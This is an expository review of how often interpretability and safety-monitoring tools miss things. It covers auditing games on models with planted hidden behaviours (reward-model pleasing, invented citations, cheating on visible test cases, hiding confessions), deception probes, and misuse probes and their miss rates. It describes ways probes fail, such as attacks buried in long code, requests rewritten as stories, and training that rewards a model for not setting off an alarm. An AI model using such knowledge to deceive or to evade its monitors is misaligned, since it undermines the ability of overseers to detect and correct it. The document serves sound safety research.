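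In 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They said the share was difficult to quantify, and the examples they published were successes. The figure is a rough estimate of how often the method produces an explanation worth checking, not how often the explanation is correct, because a researcher can be satisfied with a wrong explanation. A completeness score of 0.80 might lead a reader to expect a much higher share.

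The failures may also be concentrated on the prompts that matter most for safety. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Claude refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

### Compact proofs

Researchers can also use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. Anything the explanation leaves out lowers the accuracy they can prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

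Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

The researchers worked out that each network has a single attention head that attends more to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. On average, increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 40, 42, 5, then 42 gets about 12 times as much attention as 40, and the network answers 42.

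This explanation lets them check far fewer inputs. They proved that the network must be right on 10, 40, 42, 5 if it is right on a set of simpler inputs, such as 10, 10, 42, 5 and 40, 40, 42, 5. The simpler inputs keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, so the work falls by a factor of about four million.

They shortened the proof further by grouping small numbers together and replacing parts of the network with simple approximations. Whenever they didn't know the exact effect of something, they assumed the worst case.

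| Method of proof | Operations, roughly | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the approximation errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row, but the proven figure falls because the researcher knows less about what the network does with the details. The last two rows use the same approximations and differ only in the limits on the leftover error.

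Proofs were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the proven accuracy is a useful measure of an explanation's quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

### Why the proofs have not reached large models

Checking every input is hopeless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of only four tokens. A proof for a large model would have to rely almost entirely on understanding, and small gaps in understanding add up quickly. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the limit on the error after each layer is

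error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 1, the limit on the total error is 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that without a reason, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. Without one, the proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero.

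Until recently, somebody also had to write each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a general method for turning any crosscoder into a proof. The method gives meaningful limits for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. This makes the interactions easier to account for but has not yet produced a useful limit for a whole model.

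A proof also needs an exact definition of success. Such a definition exists for "returns the largest number", but nobody has written one for "does not deceive the user". Without one, we could not prove that a model meets that standard even if we understood the model perfectly.

### What a coverage bound would have to state

A coverage figure becomes a bound when researchers state which inputs and behaviour it covers and with what confidence. Gross and colleagues do this for the task of choosing the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their proof covers all possible lists, each equally likely, and leaves no statistical uncertainty. Variance explained and completeness are averages over a sample of text, and researchers usually report them without a confidence bound.

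Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on part of a language model. Their inputs are a sentence and every version of it that replaces words with synonyms, along with all the blends of those words that the model could represent internally. For one layer at a time, they calculate a number δ such that

largest error in any single value of the activity ≤ δ, for every input in the set

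In GPT-2, δ was below 1 for a sparse autoencoder at layer 1, but in later layers it grew so large that they doubt meaningful interpretation is possible. Retraining an autoencoder with this limit in mind reduced δ by about 90 percent. They can't yet carry the set of inputs through the whole model, so they estimate it separately at each layer from sample inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a finding from one input is a property of the model or only of that input. It proves that attention mechanisms persist for all inputs close to the original, but links such proofs across layers only in an artificial model with up to four layers.

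For a large model, a statistical bound is more realistic than a proof. Researchers who want to know how often attribution graphs explain refusals could draw 300 refusals at random from a company's records and decide in advance what counts as a success. For example, a graph might pass if suppressing the features it identifies makes the model comply and suppressing equally active features elsewhere does not. If 75 graphs pass, the estimate is 25 percent, and the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that graphs pass this test for at least about 21 percent of refusals in those records.

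A company's records might contain very few requests with scrambled spelling, so the graphs could fail on all of them and the bound would hardly change. Researchers who want to know how often the graphs fail on disguised requests would have to collect enough of them to calculate a separate bound.

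## Miss rates in audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers who want to know how often an audit misses hidden behaviours have to make their own test cases, because nobody has a collection of models known to have such behaviours.

Researchers estimate auditors' miss rates with an auditing game. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Because the first team knows the answer, it can mark the second team's report right or wrong. The estimated miss rate is the share of games that the auditors lose.

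In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was to please its reward model, the program that scores the model's answers during training. Auditors used several techniques, including a sparse autoencoder. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All four teams examined the same model, so the result covers only one behaviour. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests. Games like these are hard to repeat because human auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer.

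### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as often as the researchers like. Their benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations about AI safety, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

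The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way in tests. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. For this they used either supervised fine-tuning, with only evasive answers to copy, or a method called KTO, which added confessions as examples of what to avoid and worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

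The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up.

Some tools only change how the auditor prompts the model. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with chosen words. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. For each, the researchers also built a version that uses a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

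Five other tools use the model's internals. One is a sparse autoencoder, and another is activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The logit lens translates the activity partway through a model into the words it would predict at that point. Two steering tools add a direction to the activity, one to push the model towards honesty and the other towards confessing.

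| Tool, in addition to chat | Uses internals | Audits that found the behaviour | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling | No | 34.5–35.0% | 65.0–65.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | No | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | No | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | No | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% | 77.7% |

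The best auditor therefore missed about two planted behaviours in five, and none of the tools that use internals did as well overall as the three with a helper model. Whether access to internals helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the model under test:

| Training data for the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in detection from the five internal tools |
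|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Supervised | Almost none |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Averaged over all set-ups, the auditor found 51.3 percent of the behaviours in the easiest group of models (documents with supervised training) and 22.2 percent in the hardest (conversations with KTO). The 58 percent in the first table is an average over equal numbers of models from all four groups. A benchmark with more models from the hardest group would have produced a higher miss rate for the same tool.

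Text completion with a helper model found 86.6 percent of the behaviours in the easiest group. The test's design probably explains much of this result, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when given raw text to continue, and the auditor can read about the behaviour in them. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

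The miss rate also varied greatly between behaviours. Using chat alone, the auditor found strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Because audits of one behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, the 896 audits in each set-up carry much less information than 896 independent trials. If the rule for batches of composite material applies, with its usual planning value of 1/2 for the correlation, they carry about as much information as 28 independent trials.

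AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms. An auditor can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed with the tenth. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show what the auditor would report about a model without one.

### When a good tool does not help the auditor

Running thousands of audits is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first judged each tool by its output alone. In one check, a model that knew the planted behaviour decided whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools passed such checks but helped the auditor little, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

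One cause was that the auditor didn't use the tool much. In two thirds of the audits that offered ordinary text completion, the auditor never tried it. The version with a helper model reliably exposed some behaviours that the auditor found only about 15 percent of the time with the ordinary version.

A tool can also mislead the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its effort following up these false admissions. The auditor asked the model about a third as many questions of its own when it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program. It became better at finding deference to users (41 of 64 audits) but worse at finding the concern for animals (37 of 64).

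The third cause is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what behaviour it points to. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the visible test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which would have strongly suggested the cheating to someone who already knew about it. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

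Internal tools sometimes helped the auditor find behaviours that it usually missed with chat alone. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For the version trained on documents, with supervised training against confession, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. It also succeeded in 15 of 16 with either text completion or prefilling and a helper model, neither of which needs access to the model's internals.

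### Whether the planted behaviour is there

If a model hardly ever shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who reports nothing may be partly right, and counting the result as a miss is unfair. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked for this before using AuditBench models in their own experiments. They registered two criteria in advance:

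- The model must show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it.
- It must do so more often than the ordinary model it came from, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 screened models passed. Those that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves and favour Russia.

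These were smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B, not the Llama models behind the main AuditBench results. All of the Llama models showed their planted behaviours more strongly than ordinary Llama. That is a looser standard than a 20-point gap, and nobody has published whether they meet the stricter one.

Including unsound test models can change a miss rate considerably. Suppose an auditor finds the behaviour in 6 of 7 sound models and 1 of 6 unsound ones. The miss rate is 46 percent over all 13 models but 14 percent over the sound ones. Excluding the unsound models also has a drawback, because a real model might misbehave on only one triggering prompt in ten, and a test set chosen for clear behaviour contains no such model.

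Kane and colleagues also built clean models for comparison, which AuditBench lacks. They trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the replies, and five controls to behave well in every case. They then tried ten attacks meant to make a model reveal a hidden pattern. One attack started the model's reply with the words "Honestly, the real reason I do this is". The controls produced apparent confessions about as often as the models trained to misbehave, so a confession obtained this way was not evidence of hidden misbehaviour.

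Kane and colleagues' own method is to train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, usually updating only 3 to 25 percent of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns it faster than one that doesn't. The method separated all seven of the sound AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B. But the auditor has to suspect the right kind of behaviour beforehand, and Kane and colleagues state that they have not established a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

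### Damage from planting a behaviour

Training that plants a behaviour can also harm the rest of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in their first set of KTO models, which sometimes finished their own reply and then made up the user's next message. This happened because about 11 percent of the training examples mistakenly used a user's message as the text to learn from. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with made-up user messages fell from 66 percent to 0.6 percent.

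Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check five properties of a test model:

- how often it shows the planted behaviour
- its general knowledge
- the quality of its ordinary conversation
- whether its written reasoning still resembles the original model's
- whether its internal activity on unrelated text gives the behaviour away

Wang and colleagues list 11 earlier projects and mark which properties each one reported. All 11 reported the first property, but none fully reported conversation quality. They credit AuditBench and the 2025 four-team game with only the first property. However, Sheshadri and colleagues describe a limited check of three retrained models, which kept about 95 percent of the original model's score on instruction-following tests.

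Planting a quirk in a model can have side effects that make the quirk too hard or too easy to find, as with badly manufactured cracks. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 small models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens exposed a quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Two of the models stated false facts about baking equally often, but one had also begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation, and the lens showed fewer words related to baking in that one. An auditor using the lens would miss more quirks in damaged models than in undamaged ones. Training on documents can instead make a quirk easier to find, because it left traces of the baking quirk in the model's activity even on unrelated text.

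No single correction would fix this, because the direction of the effect varies. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models to make biased medical decisions and had an AI agent audit them. Among models biased by patients' race, those that kept more medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among models biased by gender, those that kept better conversation skills revealed less. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that the damage causes the difference.

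They do offer a way to reduce it, which is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The planted behaviour is at full strength when q is 1 and absent when q is 0. In one model that gave young patients more aggressive treatment, lowering q to 0.8 did not change how often the bias appeared. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare for the model to be useful. The model's medical accuracy improved and its reasoning became more natural as q fell.

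### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in two small open models of about a billion parameters: a set of false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions showed the quirk about equally often.

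Most of the methods add the quirk to a finished model, as AuditBench does. In a more realistic method, the researchers rewrote part of the data from a late stage of the model's original training. In this stage, called direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk only by copying the answers of a model that already has it. The table shows how often activation oracles then led an AI investigator to the quirk.

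| How the model got the quirk | Quirk identified | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All directly trained models, average | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Rewritten data in the original DPO stage | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Copied from another trained model, average | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| Copied from a model given the quirk by later DPO training | 6.0% | 94.0% |

Judging by these averages, a researcher could report a miss rate of 59 or 94 percent for the same tool, depending on how the quirk was trained into the model. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another and between the two base models, so the results don't provide a conversion factor. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which earlier work had recommended for realism, raised the detection rate in two of eight comparisons, lowered it in two and made little difference in four. Chance variation in training doesn't seem to explain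 the differences, since shuffling the training data for the baking quirk barely changed the scores.

The oracles worked from the difference in activity between the model with the quirk and the model it came from, a comparison that an auditor of a new commercial model usually can't make. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally did worse without such a comparison, and that many advanced models have no natural counterpart to compare with.

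### Scoring a tool by its predictions

Because audit results depend so much on how researchers plant the behaviour, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that models already had. They ran experiments to find which parts of the prompt caused it, and tested whether interpretability tools helped predict the results.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

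An AI investigator produced thousands of such cases by editing prompts and sampling new replies. The researchers used these to build claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. They left out claims that fell in between.

A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that Anthropic used on Opus 5. A tool's value is how much it improves the estimates over reading the conversation alone.

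None of the three tools improved the predictions. This was true for both models under study (Gemma and the smaller Qwen3-8B), and when predictors from OpenAI and Google replaced Opus. Another Claude model spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still didn't improve. The tools' output sometimes corrected a prediction, but it misled the predictor often enough to cancel the benefit.

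Karvonen and colleagues think the difference from auditing games comes from what an auditor can notice. A planted quirk often appears in a model's activity as a concept that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word absent from the prompt, so an auditor can succeed by looking for anything out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was already in the prompt. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated the connection in 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

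These tools may not be needed even for suggesting explanations, as opposed to choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, but four cases are too few to settle the matter.

Nobody needs a tool to answer the test's questions, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. Some effects of these edits may also be impossible to predict from the model's internals, and the researchers don't know what a perfect score would be. They excluded methods that alter a model's activity, because those come close to running the experiment. The test does not produce a miss rate, because every claim concerns a behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

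### From planted behaviours to natural ones

An AuditBench result supports a claim such as "this auditor, with this tool, found 58 percent of 14 behaviours planted in Llama 70B in four ways". Applying that figure to a behaviour that arose by itself in another model assumes that natural behaviours are no harder to find than planted ones. Most of the evidence suggests that they are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. The more realistic training in *The Model Organism Lottery* mostly made planted behaviours harder to find, and the tools did not help with natural behaviours in the prediction test.

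Some of the evidence suggests that natural behaviours are easier to find than planted ones. Damage to a test model can hide a quirk from the logit lens, and planted behaviours that barely work inflate the miss rate. Haiku 4.5 was also a weak auditor by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might use the same tools better. So the miss rate for planted behaviours is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

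If an auditor misses 78 percent of planted behaviours, as in AuditBench's hardest group, its failure to find anything is little reassurance unless there is a reason to think natural behaviours are easier to find. Low miss rates deserve less trust than high ones, because the auditor may have detected traces of the training that planted the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

Researchers can narrow the gap by testing on natural behaviours that somebody has already found by another route. Kane and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search by other researchers had found prompts that make this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They trained 5 percent of the adjustable parameters on examples of each behaviour and calculated

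recovered share = behaviour score after training 5 percent / behaviour score after training all of them

The result was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two, which matches the search. The result was similar for Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations. Two behaviours are too few to give a useful miss rate, and a collection built this way would contain only behaviours that some other method can find.

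## Error rates of probes that read a model's internal state

Researchers who train a probe choose one property in advance, such as deception, and collect labelled examples of it, whereas an auditor looks for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. The researchers can set some of the examples aside and count how many the probe gets wrong. Probes are therefore the part of interpretability where researchers regularly publish miss rates and false alarm rates.

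### From a score to an alarm

A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the model's activity at a chosen layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe uses the formula

score = average over tokens of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + b

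Here the x values are the activity at one token, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. Suppose a layer had only two activity values, the weights were 2 and −1, and b was −1. Three tokens with activity (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1) would have weighted sums of 2, 3 and 1. These average 2, and adding b gives the message a score of 1. Training adjusts the weights and b until examples with the property score high and the others score low.

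The probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, as the table shows for an imaginary deception probe. Its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for honest messages and 2 for deceptive ones.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 24% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
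| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

Every row describes the same probe at a different threshold, so a miss rate means little without the threshold. Error rates also depend on the test population. If some honest users often discuss fraud and their messages score 1 point higher on average, a threshold of 2.33 gives them a false alarm rate of 9 percent instead of 1 percent.

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The imaginary probe has an AUROC of 0.92, yet it misses 63 percent of deceptive messages at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, warns against treating AUROC as evidence that an alarm will work, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and nobody deploys a probe at all of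 them at once. One probe in that study averaged an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent would obey instructions planted in its data. Its AUROC was also 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

### Detection rates for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found an apparent mismatch between the published method and the released code. The probe scores whole replies, but the code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens. After the researchers corrected this, detection on a test of role-played deception fell from 96 to 73.2 percent, so the miss rate rose from 4 to about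 27 percent with the same probe weights. The drop implies that the original threshold was too low and would have raised alarms on more than 1 percent of ordinary replies.

The institute then trained probes by the same recipe on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. It told each model to lie about trivia questions that the model could answer correctly. It reported a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm, so with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a score of 0.84 would mean catching 69 percent of the lies. The probes tended to work better on more capable models.

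The probes worked much worse on 13 models that the institute had trained to lie. One of these models assumed that the user was a woman and wrote its answers accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender. The probes' median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A score of 0.52 is equivalent to catching about 5 percent of lies at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The balanced accuracy of a newer probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

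The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but few lies scored above a threshold the researchers had set using ordinary replies.

Some failures may come from narrow training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training. Adding varied writing styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from that data. This is encouraging, but an AUROC doesn't show how many lies a probe catches at a low false alarm rate. However, when the institute's probes were trained on more varied data, their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

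### Whether the test lies are lies

All of these rates depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions in a story. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that it states a falsehood sincerely.

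Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works. If it gives up when its owner looks sceptical, that is some evidence that it takes the owner's beliefs into account.

Even the simpler label "lie" can be unreliable. Liars' Bench is a 2025 collection of tests for lie detectors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one part of it, in which models answer multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity in a harmful context, such as helping to make a bioweapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model appeared to believe elsewhere. For *Did you lie?*, an AI reviewer checked the answers marked as correct and disagreed in 34 percent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled as honest. The reviewer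 could also be wrong, but if a third of the supposed lies were honest answers, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss a third of the supposed lies.

*AgentDecept*, the benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent believed or intended. An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, decides this by comparing the report with the record of what the agent did. The miss rate of the benchmark's falsification probe therefore measures disagreement with that judge, which was also one of the nine models tested as agents.

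The institute tried to make its labels more reliable by keeping only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. This is circular, because the researchers need one way of detecting lies to test another. Their test set leaves out any lie that the written reasoning does not reveal, and a probe would be most useful for detecting those lies.

### New kinds of data

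Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes show how much error rates can change between populations when the labels are easier to determine. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They set each threshold on one dataset and tested it on deliberately different ones. The table compares the simple averaging probe with the design they selected for further study.

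| Test population | Error measured | Simple probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmless conversations about cybersecurity | False alarms | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests placed among very long code | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% |
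| Conversations that gradually become attacks | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe misses nearly all attacks in long prompts because it averages over every token. If 200 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,800 tokens score −1, the average is still about −1. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage can raise an alarm by itself.

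Using the highest score creates the opposite problem, false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many parts that could score high. One design in the study caught every attack in long code but also flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

Some of these rates come from very few examples. The published false alarm rates for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the test included only 61 such conversations. The selected probe's 11.5 percent would then be 7 of 61, and the true rate could be as high as about 20 percent with 95 percent confidence.

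A little labelled data from the new setting can improve a probe. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that adding 32 labelled examples from the target population raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. These probes detected high-stakes conversations, not deception. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, they caught about 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations. A large language model instructed to read the text caught about 55 percent, but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

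A probe can also lose accuracy if developers train a model in a way that rewards it for not setting off the alarm.

### When real cases are rare

A 1 percent false alarm rate sounds low, but over a million harmless exchanges it produces about 10,000 alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

correct share = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of exchanges that are really deceptive. The table uses the corrected 2025 result, a detection rate of about 73 percent with 1 percent false alarms, and assumes that both rates stay the same in use.

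| Deceptive exchanges in a million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 7,300 | 9,900 | 42% |
| 500,000 | 365,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last row resembles a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of flags that are correct on a benchmark is a poor estimate of the share in use. Changing the threshold doesn't always solve the problem. If 2 percent of harmless cases get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least 2 percent.

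For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds, whereas crack inspectors worry more about missing a crack than about raising a false alarm.

Developers can also use a probe to select exchanges for a second check instead of acting on its alarms directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, which looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate language model also assesses the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

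Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges.

The 0.05 percent figure is the share of exchanges that were flagged. Anthropic does not say how many of those flags were correct, so the figure shows only that at most 500 exchanges per million were false alarms. It does not measure misses. The second model cannot correct the probe's misses, because exchanges that score low on the probe never reach it.

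Anthropic paid people to attack the system to find attacks it missed. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Most attempts were presumably variations on earlier ones by the same people, so the count does not give a miss rate for independent attacks.

Google DeepMind's results also informed probes that now check requests to Gemini for cyberattack misuse. Kramár and colleagues report error rates for these methods on test data but not on live traffic.

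### Bounds and populations

An aviation design value is a lower confidence bound for material made to a stated specification. Papers on probes usually report detection rates as point estimates and rarely define which future cases those rates cover.

Gao bounds the false alarm rate by sorting the scores of a set of clean cases and using one of the highest as the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among 59 clean cases, the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same reasoning makes the weakest of 29 specimens a B-basis value. Showing a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent would take 299 clean cases.

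Gao counts tasks instead of single attempts because the cases must be independent. If an agent tries a task ten times and each harmless attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 40 percent.

Gao applied the method to probes in four settings, with a limit of 10 percent on false alarms:

| What the probe predicts | AUROC | Clean cases used to set the threshold | Upper bound on false alarms | False alarms in the test | Detection rate in the test |
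|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.94 | 69 | 8.8% | 2.0% | 65% |
| A model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 372 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| An agent will obey instructions planted in its data | 0.80 | 100 | 8.9% | 18.7% | 53% |
| A web agent's task will fail | 0.87 | 23 | None | Not tested | Not tested |

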